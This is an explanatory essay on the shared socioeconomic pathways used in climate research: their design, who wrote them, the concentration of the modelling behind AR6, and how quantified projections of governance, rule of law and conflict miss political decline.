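# What the shared socioeconomic pathways leave out: politics, conflict and the Global South, and the lessons for AI scenarios

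## What are the shared socioeconomic pathways?

The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) are five alternative descriptions, numbered SSP1 to SSP5, of how world society could develop up to the year 2100. Climate researchers use them as common assumptions about population, income, education, energy sources and how well governments work, which climate models do not calculate. An international group of scenario researchers set out the concept in 2013, then published the five written accounts in 2015 and an overview of the numerical projections in 2016.

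Most studies of the future climate have to make assumptions about future society. A team estimating heat deaths in 2080 has to assume how many people will live in cities and how many will be old. A team estimating the cost of giving up coal has to assume how much energy people will want. If every team makes its own assumptions, two estimates of heat deaths may differ only because the teams disagreed about ageing, and a reader comparing the papers can't easily tell. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that periodically assesses the research, has the most papers to compare. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, argued for shared pathways partly because they let analysts group separate studies by their common assumptions and assess them together. The IPCC already had a common set of scenarios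 dating from 2000, but their makers mainly wanted to cover a wide range of emissions, so the scenarios were less useful for studying who would be harmed.

### Combining a society with a climate

The SSPs do not include climate change, which is covered by a separate set of representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The original four RCPs are possible courses of greenhouse gas concentrations over the century. Their labels (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5) give the approximate radiative forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that human activity adds to the climate system. Many different societies can produce roughly the same forcing, so climate modellers could use the RCPs to project temperatures and rainfall while other researchers were still writing the SSPs.

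The third ingredient is a set of shared policy assumptions about how governments cut emissions, such as how soon countries join a common effort and whether that effort covers forests and farming. Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2016), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*, paired SSP1 with global collaboration from 2020 and SSP3 with a slow start, in which lower-income regions join only between 2030 and 2050.

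The SSPs and the levels of forcing can be laid out as the two sides of a grid. A study that combines them fills one or more squares, and comparing squares with the same forcing shows how much the society matters. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) cites a global analysis in which exposure to climate risks across several sectors roughly doubles between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubles again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure is 8 to 32 times greater under SSP3 than under SSP1, so on these figures the kind of society they live in matters at least as much as the amount of warming.

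### Two axes, and working backwards

The two broad responses to climate change are mitigation, which means cutting emissions, and adaptation, which means adjusting to the effects of climate change. The designers laid out the SSPs on two axes, one for how hard a society would find mitigation and one for how hard it would find adaptation.

In their 2013 paper, O'Neill and colleagues defined the challenges to mitigation and adaptation. Challenges to mitigation include factors that raise emissions when there is no climate policy, such as fast population growth or an economy that runs on coal. They also include factors that leave a society poorly able to act, namely too little technology or money, weak institutions and a lack of political will. Challenges to adaptation depend on exposure (people and property in harm's way, for instance on a low coast), sensitivity (a storm surge does more harm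 where the housing is poor) and adaptive capacity (such as a working public health system). Neither axis includes the amount of warming or the strictness of the climate target, which belong to the RCPs.

Earlier scenario builders had mostly started with assumptions about society and worked out the consequences. The IPCC's 2000 set had two axes, one running from economic to environmental priorities and the other from global to regional ones, and its builders worked out the emissions each combination would produce. The SSP designers instead started with an outcome, such as "hard to mitigate, easy to adapt", and then asked what sort of society would produce it.

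This order of work shaped the pathways' assumptions about birth rates. Demographers have no widely accepted theory of how birth rates will change in countries where they are already low. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015), in *The roads ahead*, therefore chose those rates mainly to strengthen the challenge each pathway was meant to present, or to widen the range across the set. In SSP3, rich countries have few births and little immigration, so their populations are very old and could find some climate impacts harder to bear.

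The SSP designers were looking for whatever makes emissions harder to cut or climate change harder to live with. Much of social life has little bearing on either, so a subject's absence from the SSPs is not necessarily an oversight. Politics clearly does have a bearing, and the designers agreed, listing institutions, inequality and poverty among the critical determinants of how well a society can adapt.

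### The five pathways

Four of the SSPs sit in the corners of the space between the two axes, and SSP2 sits in the middle.

- SSP1, "Sustainability" (low challenges to both mitigation and adaptation). The world shifts gradually towards inclusive development within environmental limits, and governments, companies and civil society cooperate better. Spending on health and education slows population growth, and inequality falls both between and within countries. High-income countries accept somewhat slower growth in exchange for well-being.
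- SSP2, "Middle of the road" (moderate challenges to both). Social and economic trends stay close to historical patterns, so some countries do well while others fall short of expectations. Most economies are politically stable, and institutions make slow progress on development goals.
- SSP3, "Regional rivalry" (high challenges to both). Nationalism, security fears and regional conflicts turn countries inward, trade barriers go up, and several regions become more authoritarian. Investment in education and technology declines, economies grow slowly, and population grows fast in developing countries.
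- SSP4, "Inequality" (low challenges to mitigation, high to adaptation). Unequal schooling and opportunity split the world into a well-connected, educated society and a poor one that works in low-technology jobs. A small elite holds power even in democracies, and unrest becomes more common. That elite has the expertise to cut emissions quickly, while much of the population has little protection against a changing climate.
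- SSP5, "Fossil-fuelled development" (high challenges to mitigation, low to adaptation). Open markets, innovation and strong investment in people bring very rapid growth, on the back of abundant fossil fuels and energy-hungry lifestyles. Poor countries develop fast and their institutions improve, a combination for which O’Neill and colleagues saw little historical precedent.

The designers included SSP2 as a central case, not as the most likely future. Scenario specialists usually recommend an even number of scenarios so that nobody can treat the middle one as a forecast, but users of earlier sets had picked a favourite anyway, so the group decided it might as well supply a proper middle scenario. The designers also accepted that other pathways could have filled the same five positions. They mention, for example, a version of SSP1 in which people consume much less and economies grow far less.

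### Narratives, quantified drivers and emissions scenarios

"The SSPs" can mean three different things, and an objection to one of them need not touch the other two.

The narratives, the written descriptions summarised above, come first. They cover things that are hard to project as numbers, such as the quality of institutions or political stability. The entries in the accompanying tables are also in words. The entry for institutions in SSP4, for example, is "Effective for political and business elite, not for rest of society".

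The second layer, the quantified drivers, consists of country-by-country projections of population, education, urbanisation and gross domestic product (GDP). Everything else in the basic narratives is described only in words. One team projected population and education together because women's schooling strongly affects birth rates. Three teams projected GDP, using growth models that emphasise different drivers of development, such as the tendency of poor countries to catch up with rich ones. Riahi and colleagues took one of these projections as the standard version. Across the five pathways, world population in 2100 ranges from about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 to 12.6 billion in SSP3. Average income in 2100 ranges from around $20,000 per person in SSP3 to almost $140,000 in SSP5, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

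The third layer adds emissions, which come from integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and emissions. Modelling teams enter the population and GDP figures and interpret the narrative to set assumptions about technology costs, fuel supplies, diets and so on. The models then project energy use, farmland and greenhouse gas emissions over time. Six teams took part, though not every team ran every SSP. For each SSP, the group chose one run as the "marker", the version it recommends to other researchers. Without new climate policy, projected yearly carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from about 25 billion tonnes to more than 120 billion.

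The teams then added policies to see how far each society could cut its emissions. They could not fill every square of the grid. No IAM reached the lowest forcing level, 2.6 watts per square metre, under SSP3, and only SSP5 produced emissions high enough for 8.5. Riahi and colleagues warned against reading too much into such failures. A model can fail to find a solution for technical or economic reasons, and political and social obstacles can block a real-world transformation that the model finds feasible.

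The names that climate modellers used for the resulting scenarios make the layers hard to tell apart. "SSP5-8.5" belongs to the third layer and combines the society of SSP5 with enough emissions to reach a forcing of 8.5. Critics who call SSP5-8.5 implausible are usually objecting to the amount of coal in it, and that objection does not apply to SSP5's projections of schooling or population. The narratives of SSP3 and SSP4 both include conflict, but none of the four quantified drivers measures it, so whether "the SSPs" include conflict depends on which layer is meant.

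### No climate policy, no climate damage

The five basic SSPs assume that climate change does not lower anyone's income, for example through worse floods or droughts, and that governments adopt no new climate policies. Both omissions are deliberate, because the SSPs serve as a reference case. A researcher who wants to know how warming affects harvests needs a starting world in which warming has not already reduced them. Otherwise, the researcher would count the damage twice. Similarly, researchers can measure the effect of a carbon tax only by comparison with a world without one.

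In 2013 O'Neill and colleagues granted that pathways without climate effects may not be plausible as accounts of the future, and in the 2020 evaluation O'Neill and colleagues reported that people outside research often find such worlds unrealistic. But the designers excluded only climate change and the responses to it. The narratives do include trade policy, education policy and the form of government. The double-counting argument therefore doesn't justify the omission of wars and pandemics that have nothing to do with the climate.

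These five pathways are called "basic" to distinguish them from SSP extensions, which add detail for a sector, region or variable while staying consistent with one of the five. Researchers disagree about whether extensions can supply what the basic pathways lack.

### Use in research, and the newest scenarios

For the 2020 evaluation, O'Neill and colleagues counted 1,378 analyses from 2014 to 2019 that used or developed the SSPs. More than half concerned climate impacts, adaptation and vulnerability. Over 890 used the population projections, over 780 the GDP projections, over 580 the narratives, over 160 the urbanisation projections and over 60 the education projections, and many used more than one of these. The gap between the GDP and narrative counts means that at least about 200 studies used the GDP figures without the narratives. Those studies therefore left out anything in the narratives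 that the GDP figures don't capture. The climate models behind the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) of 2021 to 2023 also used emissions scenarios built on the SSPs.

The newest climate-model scenarios are named after their course of emissions and no longer have "SSP" in their names. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven for the next round of coordinated model runs, which will feed the IPCC's seventh assessment. They are High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. The set no longer includes a no-policy baseline. Medium continues the policies in force in 2025, and High assumes that governments roll existing ones back. The scenarios still leave climate damage to later studies. The top of the emissions range is also lower, because Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge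 the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible.

The CMIP7 scenarios still take their assumptions about society from the SSPs. Other storylines could have served, but Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that the IAM teams kept the SSPs for practical reasons, as the numbers already existed and the models could already run them. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the original quantified drivers with their 2024 update and finds that the update has about a billion more people in SSP2 in 2100, and income per person about 10 to 25% lower in most of the pathways.

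Hausfather also lists the pathway each scenario uses. Four of the seven use SSP2, and Very Low uses SSP1. High-to-Low uses SSP5, whose wealth and technology make a late turnaround more plausible. High uses SSP3. The modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 could produce similar emissions, and they preferred SSP3 because its people would have a harder time adapting, which makes it more useful for studying damage. None of the seven uses SSP4, the pathway in which a small elite holds most of the power.

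## Who wrote them, and from where?

The scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment still draw on SSP narratives that twelve researchers published in 2015. Eleven worked at institutions in the United States or Europe, and the twelfth worked in Bangkok for a Swedish institute. Critics object to this narrowness in itself and suspect that it caused other faults, such as a thin treatment of politics. But it is hard to show that other people would have written something different.

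### How the narratives came to be written

Researchers agreed on the framework for the SSPs at an IPCC workshop in Berlin in November 2010. A year later, at a three-day meeting at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, they adopted a first version of all five narratives. O'Neill, Carter and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature and Use of New Socioeconomic Pathways for Climate Change Research*, report that 65 researchers attended. About a third came from integrated assessment modelling and another third from the study of climate impacts and adaptation. The participant list has 64 names. Fourteen of these people worked at NCAR, and only one worked for a national institution in a developing country, China's National Institute for Communicable Disease Control and Prevention.

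On the first day, five modelling teams, from Japan, the United States, the Netherlands, Austria and Germany, presented results from running trial versions of the SSPs in their IAMs. Four discussion groups then sketched narratives in parallel. The next day, participants heard proposals about what the narratives should cover, including the results of a formal survey of experts, and began merging the sketches into one narrative per pathway. The full meeting adopted the results on the third day. Participants wrote most of SSP5 at the meeting, and the chairs and rapporteurs of the discussion groups wrote up the other four afterwards. Participants also discussed a sixth pathway, a different interpretation of SSP2, but did not develop it.

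A later meeting reviewed the drafts again, with early numbers for the key drivers. The twelve authors then took over the revision. O'Neill and colleagues recount that they posted drafts for the scientific community to review and considered 38 pages of comments from 18 reviewers. That is a small number of reviewers for narratives that so much later research has relied on. O'Neill and colleagues describe their method as essentially expert judgement. They combined features of society into a story, checked whether it produced the intended mix of challenges, and tried again if it did not.

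The 2011 Boulder list of important elements included "global power structures" and the quality of governance under policies and institutions. In the 2015 tables, that heading covers international cooperation, environmental policy, policy orientation and institutions. SSP4 still describes a small elite that holds power, but the balance of power between countries no longer has its own entry. It is unclear whether a different group of authors would have kept it.

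The authors also borrowed from older scenario sets, which shared a few recurring themes, such as economic growth and regional integration. O'Neill and colleagues say these themes may recur because they matter for climate change, or because the field has locked itself into one way of framing the subject. The second explanation is close to the critics' view.

The table shows where the twelve authors worked, and where the three teams that projected GDP were based.

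| Country | Authors of the narratives | Teams behind the GDP projections |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 (two at NCAR, one each at the University of Washington, the University of Denver, Columbia University and Hunter College) | none |
| Germany | 2 (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, or PIK; University of Stuttgart) | PIK |
| Netherlands | 2 (PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency; Wageningen University) | none |
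| Austria | 1 (International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, or IIASA) | IIASA |
| Thailand | 1 (Bangkok office of the Stockholm Environment Institute) | none |
| France | none | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |

Both columns list employers, and a researcher working in Boulder may have grown up or done fieldwork anywhere. Still, no institution based in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or China appears in either column.

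### The emissions scenarios behind AR6

The narratives are only one layer of the SSPs. Modelling teams produce another, the emissions scenarios, and researchers have measured how concentrated that work is and some of the effects. Before AR6, teams could submit scenarios to a shared database, and many of the headline figures in the IPCC's mitigation report came from it. The database covers more than the SSP project, but three of the four models that dominate it (REMIND, MESSAGE and IMAGE) belong to teams that presented trial runs at Boulder.

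Teams submitted 2,304 global scenarios, of which 1,202 passed quality checks and received a climate assessment, an estimate of the warming they would cause. Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, found that four models produced two-thirds of the 1,202 and a single study produced almost half. Teams had submitted scenarios from more than 50 models, but only 13 models had any among the 1,202. Most of the models come from European institutions, with the United States second, according to *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, an article from CICERO, the Oslo institute where Sognnaes and Peters work.

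Sognnaes and Peters report in *Supplementary Information to ‘Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings’* that the largest study, a project called ENGAGE, supplied 591 of the 1,202 scenarios, or 49%. Those scenarios are less concentrated than this share suggests, because nine IAMs took part. The project produced so many because it ran two types of scenario for about 17 different limits on total carbon dioxide emissions. The counts for individual models are more informative. REMIND, from Germany, has 297 scenarios, while Brazil's COFFEE has 65, about 5% of the total. The team behind C3IAM, a Chinese model, submitted 14, of which five passed the quality checks and none received a climate assessment.

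The imbalance changed figures that governments use. In AR6, the median scenario that holds warming to 1.5°C cuts greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, and governments included that number in the plan they agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. REMIND produced 41 of the 97 scenarios in this group, and its scenarios tend to cut emissions slowly at first and faster later. Sognnaes and Peters calculate that without REMIND, the median cut would be 50%, and the median fall in coal use by 2050 would be 83% instead of 95%. Giving each model equal weight brings the 2030 figure to 45%, but weighting can't make up for models that are missing from the database.

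The number of people involved is small too. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, analysed all 33,585 references in the IPCC's six mitigation reports. On average, twelve people wrote or co-wrote more than half of the IAM research cited in each report. The early reports lower that average, since one researcher wrote or co-wrote all the IAM research cited in the first report, while 23 accounted for half of it in AR6. More than half of the IAM researchers worked in the United States, Germany or the Netherlands. IAM research also made up a smaller share of the references in AR6 than before, so the group has grown slightly but lost some of its influence. Even so, about four in five of those 23 researchers also helped write AR6.

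### Attempts to widen the circle

Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*, explain Europe's large contribution by funding and by the way projects admit teams. They count 937 of the 1,336 scenarios in AR6 as coming from model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run the same scenarios and compare the results. In the 1990s and 2000s, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum coordinated most of these projects. It invited known teams, some of which the US government funded, while the rest had to find their own money. Since the 2010s, the European Union has funded most projects, and a team generally has to belong to a project's consortium to take part.

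Fujimori and colleagues want to open every stage of this process to anyone who runs an IAM. A central organisation would judge proposals for new comparisons, and they suggest the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the modellers' own association, for this role. The organisers of each project would publish its protocol, the instructions for the teams' model runs, before the modelling began. Outsiders could criticise it, and teams could ask for changes or look for funding. Any team could then submit results, subject to quality checks, and the data would become public once the papers were published. Climate modellers already work in roughly this way. Two years earlier, in *AR6 scenarios database*, Peters, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) had concluded that the curation of the database favoured particular models, and had drawn lessons from the climate modellers.

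An open call doesn't create modelling teams where there are none. Technical demands also limit who can take part, because few IAMs cover every greenhouse gas that a climate assessment needs. Fujimori and colleagues suggest standard figures to fill such gaps, but they concede that training and sustaining new teams takes long-term funding, which no mechanism yet provides. China and Brazil already have experienced teams and would probably benefit soonest. Six of the proposal's fourteen authors attended the Boulder workshop, so it comes from the centre of the field rather than from its critics.

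The working group now leading a revision of the SSPs, which should run until 2030, described itself as "heavily focused on the Global North" in IAMC's *Call for SEP Working Group members*. The call named nine members and sought at least five more, with nominations due by 31 July 2026. By November, the list on University of Denver's *Scenario Evolution Process* page had thirteen names. Muhammad Awais, Crystal Drakes, Laura Pereira, Roberto Valdivia and Da Zhang had joined, meeting the minimum of five, and Alex de Sherbinin had left. The page gives affiliations only for the three chairs, who work in Denver, at the University of Waterloo in Canada and at IIASA, so the list alone does not show how much the group's geography has changed.

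The leadership has changed much less. All three chairs were at Boulder in 2011, and seven of the 20 members of the international committee coordinating the revision are among the twelve people who wrote the original narratives. The organisers have committed to including researchers from the Global South, but volunteers launched the process, and the University of Denver is still appealing for money to pay for travel from poorer countries.

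### Do other authors write different futures?

None of this shows that the SSPs are wrong. A projection of Nigeria's population made in Austria may be better or worse than one made in Lagos, and finding out requires checking the projection. The argument from authorship also needs evidence that people elsewhere, given the same job, come up with different futures.

The AR6 database offers only a weak test of whether a model's origin affects its results. Removing REMIND changes the headline figures, but most of the remaining models are also European or American, so the change largely reflects differences among Northern models. COFFEE, the Brazilian model, reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions at a markedly different date from the median, but Sognnaes and Peters note the same of the American models GCAM and C-ROADS and the European model POLES. The comparison therefore doesn't set the Southern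 model apart, though one model is very little evidence.

More material is available on the narratives, because their designers expected people elsewhere to adapt them. O'Neill and colleagues defended starting with a global story because local prospects depend partly on things like energy prices and trade, and because a global story helps researchers choose local assumptions. They also wanted any revision to use the lessons from regional work. *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 155 studies published between 2014 and 2021 that extended the SSPs to particular regions.

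Much of this regional work came from the same countries as the SSPs. The first authors worked mainly in Western Europe, the United States, Japan and China, and none had an affiliation in Africa. Researchers based in the country under study carried out 68% of the studies, but 81% of those about the Global North. About two-thirds of the 155 studies were quantitative and mostly took the global assumptions as given. Only nine were qualitative or mixed studies that worked upwards from local views, even though Pedde and colleagues had searched specifically for such studies.

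Where researchers did consult local people, the resulting scenarios sometimes differed from the global pathways. Participants in Hungary doubted that the fossil-fuelled boom of SSP5 was credible for their country, and their version diverged from it. Participants in Flensburg, northern Germany, wanted "as little change as possible", so the researchers replaced SSP4 with a future more like SSP2. In Lienz, Austria, the local scenarios closely matched the global ones.

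All three places are in Europe, so it doesn't take an author from the Global South to produce a different future. Local participation doesn't guarantee one, and it can even narrow the range of scenarios. The people of Flensburg dropped the pathway about inequality because they preferred something familiar, which is a poor reason to leave out a scenario, because an unwelcome future can still happen.

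The studies set in poorer countries seem to have changed the emphasis of the SSPs more than their storylines. For Bhutan, researchers used workshops and published literature to add Gross National Happiness, the country's official measure of well-being. Pedde and colleagues find that local versions of SSP1 like this one add cultural preservation and social satisfaction to the usual focus on GDP, but judge these additions consistent with the global SSP1. In a study in Brazil, researchers asked local participants how changes in farmers' perceptions would affect livelihoods and the environment. This study belongs to a group that typically expanded parts of an SSP without writing a full narrative. The narratives for West Africa started from the global assumptions.

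The design of these studies limits how different their futures could be. An SSP extension must start from one of the five global stories, and many teams prioritized consistency with the original. A group in Dakar could rewrite what SSP3 means for Senegal, but it could not decide that the challenges to mitigation and adaptation were the wrong axes to start from. The review may therefore understate how far other authors would diverge if they were not extending the SSPs. A fairer test would compare the five with long-range global scenarios that people in Africa, Asia or Latin America had written from scratch. Pedde and colleagues could not make that comparison because they admitted only studies that extended the SSPs. Without it, the list of authors is a good reason for critics to examine particular assumptions, but it is not evidence against any of them.

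## What becomes of politics when the narratives are turned into numbers?

Politics largely defines two of the five worlds in the SSP narratives. The full-length narratives, which O’Neill and colleagues published as an appendix in 2015, go into more political detail than the one-paragraph summaries. Some critics nevertheless complain that the pathways contain no politics. *The Five Nation States of Our Socio-Economic Climate Futures* (2026), an article in *World Futures Review*, calls the SSPs "apolitical". This is wrong as a description of the narratives, but the criticism is much stronger when applied to the numbers.

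### Politics in the narratives

In the full version of SSP3, the world splits into regional blocs, much as in the Cold War but with more than two poles. The blocs sometimes come into conflict, directly or through proxies. The spread of authoritarian regimes makes institutions less effective on balance. Government and business become entangled, which leads to considerable corruption. In SSP4, national institutions work mainly for top earners and businesses, and the people who lose out lack the resources to organise. The milder pathways have political content too. Corruption falls and the rule of law is strong or improving in SSP1 and SSP5, while SSP2 has moderate corruption and tensions that rarely escalate.

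The tables that accompany the narratives condense some of this into short entries:

| Pathway | Institutions | Policy orientation | Participation in society |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Effective, nationally and internationally | Sustainable development | High |
| SSP2 | Uneven, modestly effective | Weak focus on sustainability | Medium |
| SSP3 | Weak global institutions; national governments dominate decisions | Security | Low |
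| SSP4 | Effective only for the political and business elite | Benefit of that elite | Low |
| SSP5 | Increasingly effective, geared to competitive markets | Development, free markets, education and health | High |

None of the four quantified drivers measures any of this, including the quality of institutions and the type of regime. IIASA, which hosts the SSP database, keeps a separate collection of later projections for narrative elements "not explicitly modeled in the original scenarios".

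In the SSP3 narrative, growth is slow partly because of poor international cooperation and low investment in education, so the low GDP figures reflect some of the pathway's nationalism. But nobody can infer a country's politics from its GDP figure. A country with an income of $5,000 per person in 2060 might be a corrupt dictatorship or a well-run democracy that started out very poor.

### Working back from income to governance

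Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues (2026) argue in *Climate futures require politics*, a comment in *Nature Communications*, that this loss undermines the conclusions researchers draw from the scenarios. They are concerned with political development, meaning changes in things like the quality of institutions, the rule of law and the maintenance of peace. They think institutions and violent conflict matter most for climate policy, because both affect whether governments adopt and carry out policies and how well a society copes with climate impacts. They complain that the narratives treat these subjects vaguely and inconsistently, and that the quantified assessments then omit them.

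Several research teams have since tried to supply the missing political projections. Leininger and colleagues plot three of them, for the rule of law, governance and armed conflict, and find that political conditions hardly worsen in any, even under SSP3. They attribute this to the method, which derives political conditions from the pathways' existing drivers.

The governance projections show how this happens. Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2020), in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, started from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a World Bank dataset that combines the perceptions of businesses, citizens and experts. It has six components: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. Andrijevic and colleagues averaged the six into one score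 between 0 and 1. They then fitted this equation to data from 173 countries for 1995 to 2015:

$$\text{governance}_{i,t} = \beta_1 \ln(\text{GDP per person})_{i,t} + \beta_2\,\text{education}_{i,t} + \beta_3\,\text{gender gap}_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *i* stands for a country and *t* for a year. Education is the share of people with post-secondary schooling, and the gender gap is the difference between men's and women's average years at school. α covers lasting features of a country that the other variables miss, such as its culture, γ covers shocks that hit every country in the same year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The three β coefficients measure how governance has varied with income, schooling and the gender gap. Andrijevic and colleagues chose these variables partly on the basis of modernisation theory, the view that economic and educational development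 are central to improving the rule of law.

To project governance to 2100, Andrijevic and colleagues kept the β coefficients and put in the SSP figures for income and schooling. Because income enters as a logarithm, each doubling of a country's income adds the same amount to its score. The score can fall only if the country becomes poorer, its share of graduates shrinks or women fall further behind men in schooling. This hardly ever happens in the SSPs, and the researchers note that no country's socio-economic development declines even in SSP3. The nationalism in that narrative slows growth, but growth stays above zero, so the equation projects slightly better governance.

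The narratives also enter the calculation through α, the country term. Andrijevic and colleagues assumed that in SSP1 all countries' terms would converge by 2130 on a level that only a quarter of countries exceed today. Convergence takes until 2180 in SSP5 and until 2250 in SSP2 and SSP4. In SSP3 the terms do not converge, and each country keeps its present one. They based these rates on how far each narrative reduces inequality between countries. They could have made the terms deteriorate in SSP3 to represent the spread of authoritarian rule. Because they did not, the result for SSP3 is near-stagnation, although its institutions are supposed to be getting worse.

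The equation may be right and the narrative too gloomy. Richer and better-educated countries tend to have better governance, and eighty years of even slow growth might improve it. But Andrijevic and colleagues claim only that income and good governance move together, not that income causes good governance. If bad government also slows growth, an authoritarian turn could damage institutions years before it shows up in GDP. Income can also keep rising while politics deteriorates. Leininger and colleagues cite a review of world politics in 2024 that describes 25 years of "autocratization", a shift towards authoritarian rule. The world economy grew in nearly all of those years.

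### More people under weak governments

The projections still differ a great deal between pathways, mainly for poor countries. Germany and Japan score highly in all of them. For countries such as Somalia or Nigeria, projections can range from stagnation to a threefold improvement, depending on the choice between SSP1 and SSP3.

Andrijevic and colleagues define governance as weak if it falls below the median country's score in 2015. Weak governance almost disappears by 2050 in SSP1, while in SSP2 about 1.5 billion people in about 40 countries still live with it. In SSP3, about 3 billion people live with weak governance in 2050, or 30% of the world's population. By 2100 the number rises to about 5 billion, or about 40% of a world population of 12.6 billion.

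In SSP3, the average person's political situation gets worse in the second half of the century even if no country's institutions do, apparently because populations grow fastest where governance is already weak. The graphs that Leininger and colleagues drew do not show this, because they give every country equal weight, so that a small island state counts as much as Nigeria. Their criticism is a little too sweeping, but it still holds, because institutions become less effective on balance in the narrative, whereas in the projections more people are born in countries where institutions were already weak.

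### The rule of law and conflict

A team from the German Institute of Development and Sustainability and Goethe University Frankfurt projected the rule of law for SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3. The team used an index of equality before the law and individual liberty from V-Dem, a research project in which experts score countries' political systems. According to IIASA's *Rule of Law* (2023), the projections also depend on the pathways' economic and demographic figures and on historical patterns. In SSP1 the rule of law improves so much in every region that the team calls the result "potentially unrealistic". In SSP3 the global average levels off at its highest recent value.

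Leininger and colleagues project no decline in the rule of law under SSP3, describing the trend as stagnation in one passage and slight improvement in another. The SSP3 narrative never mentions the rule of law by name, but authoritarian regimes gain ground in many parts of that world, and it is hard to see how legal equality and personal liberty would hold at their best level in years.

The conflict projections get worse in SSP3 and SSP4 because population grows rapidly in both pathways and, in the underlying model, a large population strongly predicts war. But the projected risk at the end of the century is no higher than levels the world has experienced in recent decades. Political projections worsen when a driver moves in the wrong direction, as population does here. The governance projections don't decline because they rely on income and education, which don't decline in the pathways.

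The three graphs test the SSP extensions, since the basic SSPs have no governance figures to test. They are good evidence that the quantified drivers change too smoothly for this method to produce political decay. Leininger and colleagues go further and conclude that the SSPs probably overestimate how feasible climate action will be. This is plausible, because a corrupt or fractured state will struggle to enforce a carbon tax, but the graphs don't measure feasibility. A direct test would compare the emissions cuts achievable in an IAM with and without political decline.

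Andrijevic and colleagues used their governance scores to project "adaptation readiness", an index of how well a country can attract and use investment in adaptation. Governance and readiness correlate at 0.93, partly because governance is part of the readiness index. Most developing countries barely reach a good readiness score by 2050, even in SSP1 and SSP5. Readiness hardly changes in SSP3, but it can't fall much because the governance scores can't. A study that used these figures to estimate flood deaths in SSP3 would therefore probably underestimate them for any country whose government breaks down.

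Andrijevic and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2020, calling it "scenario optimism" and giving Syria as an example of the sudden decline that their projections miss. Andrijevic (2023) repeated the warning that the SSPs were not designed to capture the rapid deterioration that comes with a war. Andrijevic also wrote the 2026 comment with five others, so this criticism comes partly from someone who helped make the projections.

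### Democracy in the storylines and the indicators

Both of these projections concern how well governments work, and the rule-of-law index also covers liberty. Xexakis, Spatharidou and Bala (2026), in *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, asked how democratic the pathways are. They analysed the storylines with the Narrative Policy Framework, a method from policy studies that breaks a story into its setting, characters, plot and moral. They found too few narratives that centre explicitly on democratic principles such as participation, accountability and justice. *Interactions between climate change mitigation scenarios and climate democracy* (2025), a report on the same analysis from the EU-funded project RETOOL, gives SSP1 as a rare example. People also take part in politics more in SSP5, but that pathway's plot centres on markets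 and growth.

Xexakis and colleagues then examined numerical indicators for the SSPs under the same principles and found that they diverge from the storylines. In SSP3, the RETOOL report's example, government effectiveness and human development fall in almost no country by 2050 despite widespread regional conflict. This probably doesn't independently confirm what Leininger and colleagues found. Andrijevic and colleagues produced the main set of government-effectiveness projections for the SSPs, and if Xexakis and colleagues used that set, they found the same problem a second time. The analysis of the storylines adds new evidence that democracy is a minor theme even in the part of the SSPs that includes politics.

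The third part of the analysis covers the AR6 emissions scenarios, in which regions that score highly on democracy-related indicators also tend to do well at cutting emissions. This agrees with research on real countries. But IAMs do not represent political institutions systematically, so the pattern is not evidence that democracy reduces emissions in the models. It could arise because rich regions tend to be more democratic and also have more money and technology for cutting emissions.

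### Power and the people who hold it

Projected governance scores for every year to 2100 would still largely leave out a country's politics, which is also about who wants what and who is strong enough to get it. The narratives mostly describe conditions, such as weak institutions or low social cohesion. No named state pursues a strategy in any of them, and trade unions do not appear.

In the SSP1 narrative, governments phase out fossil fuel subsidies, especially for coal and oil, and change taxes to favour the environment. Occasional tragedies show the public how harmful environmental damage is, and growing groups of supporters push for change. The narrative mentions "some resistance" to many of these developments but does not identify who resists. Coal companies, miners and governments that depend on oil revenue would all have reason to resist, and they would use different means. For example,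 a mining union can strike, and an oil exporter can block an international agreement.

SSP4 comes closest to having actors with interests. It has a political and business elite, an oligopoly in fossil fuels, and energy companies that hedge against volatile prices by investing in coal and unconventional oil as well as low-carbon sources. The designers rate the challenges to mitigation as low because powerful global businesses can apply effective climate policies "once it is in their interest to act". But the narrative doesn't explain why acting would become in their interest. Some of these companies own coal and oil that a strict climate policy would make worthless, and they might use their power to delay it. The designers count political will as part of the challenge, yet their low rating rests on the elite's ability to cut emissions and leaves open whether it would want to.

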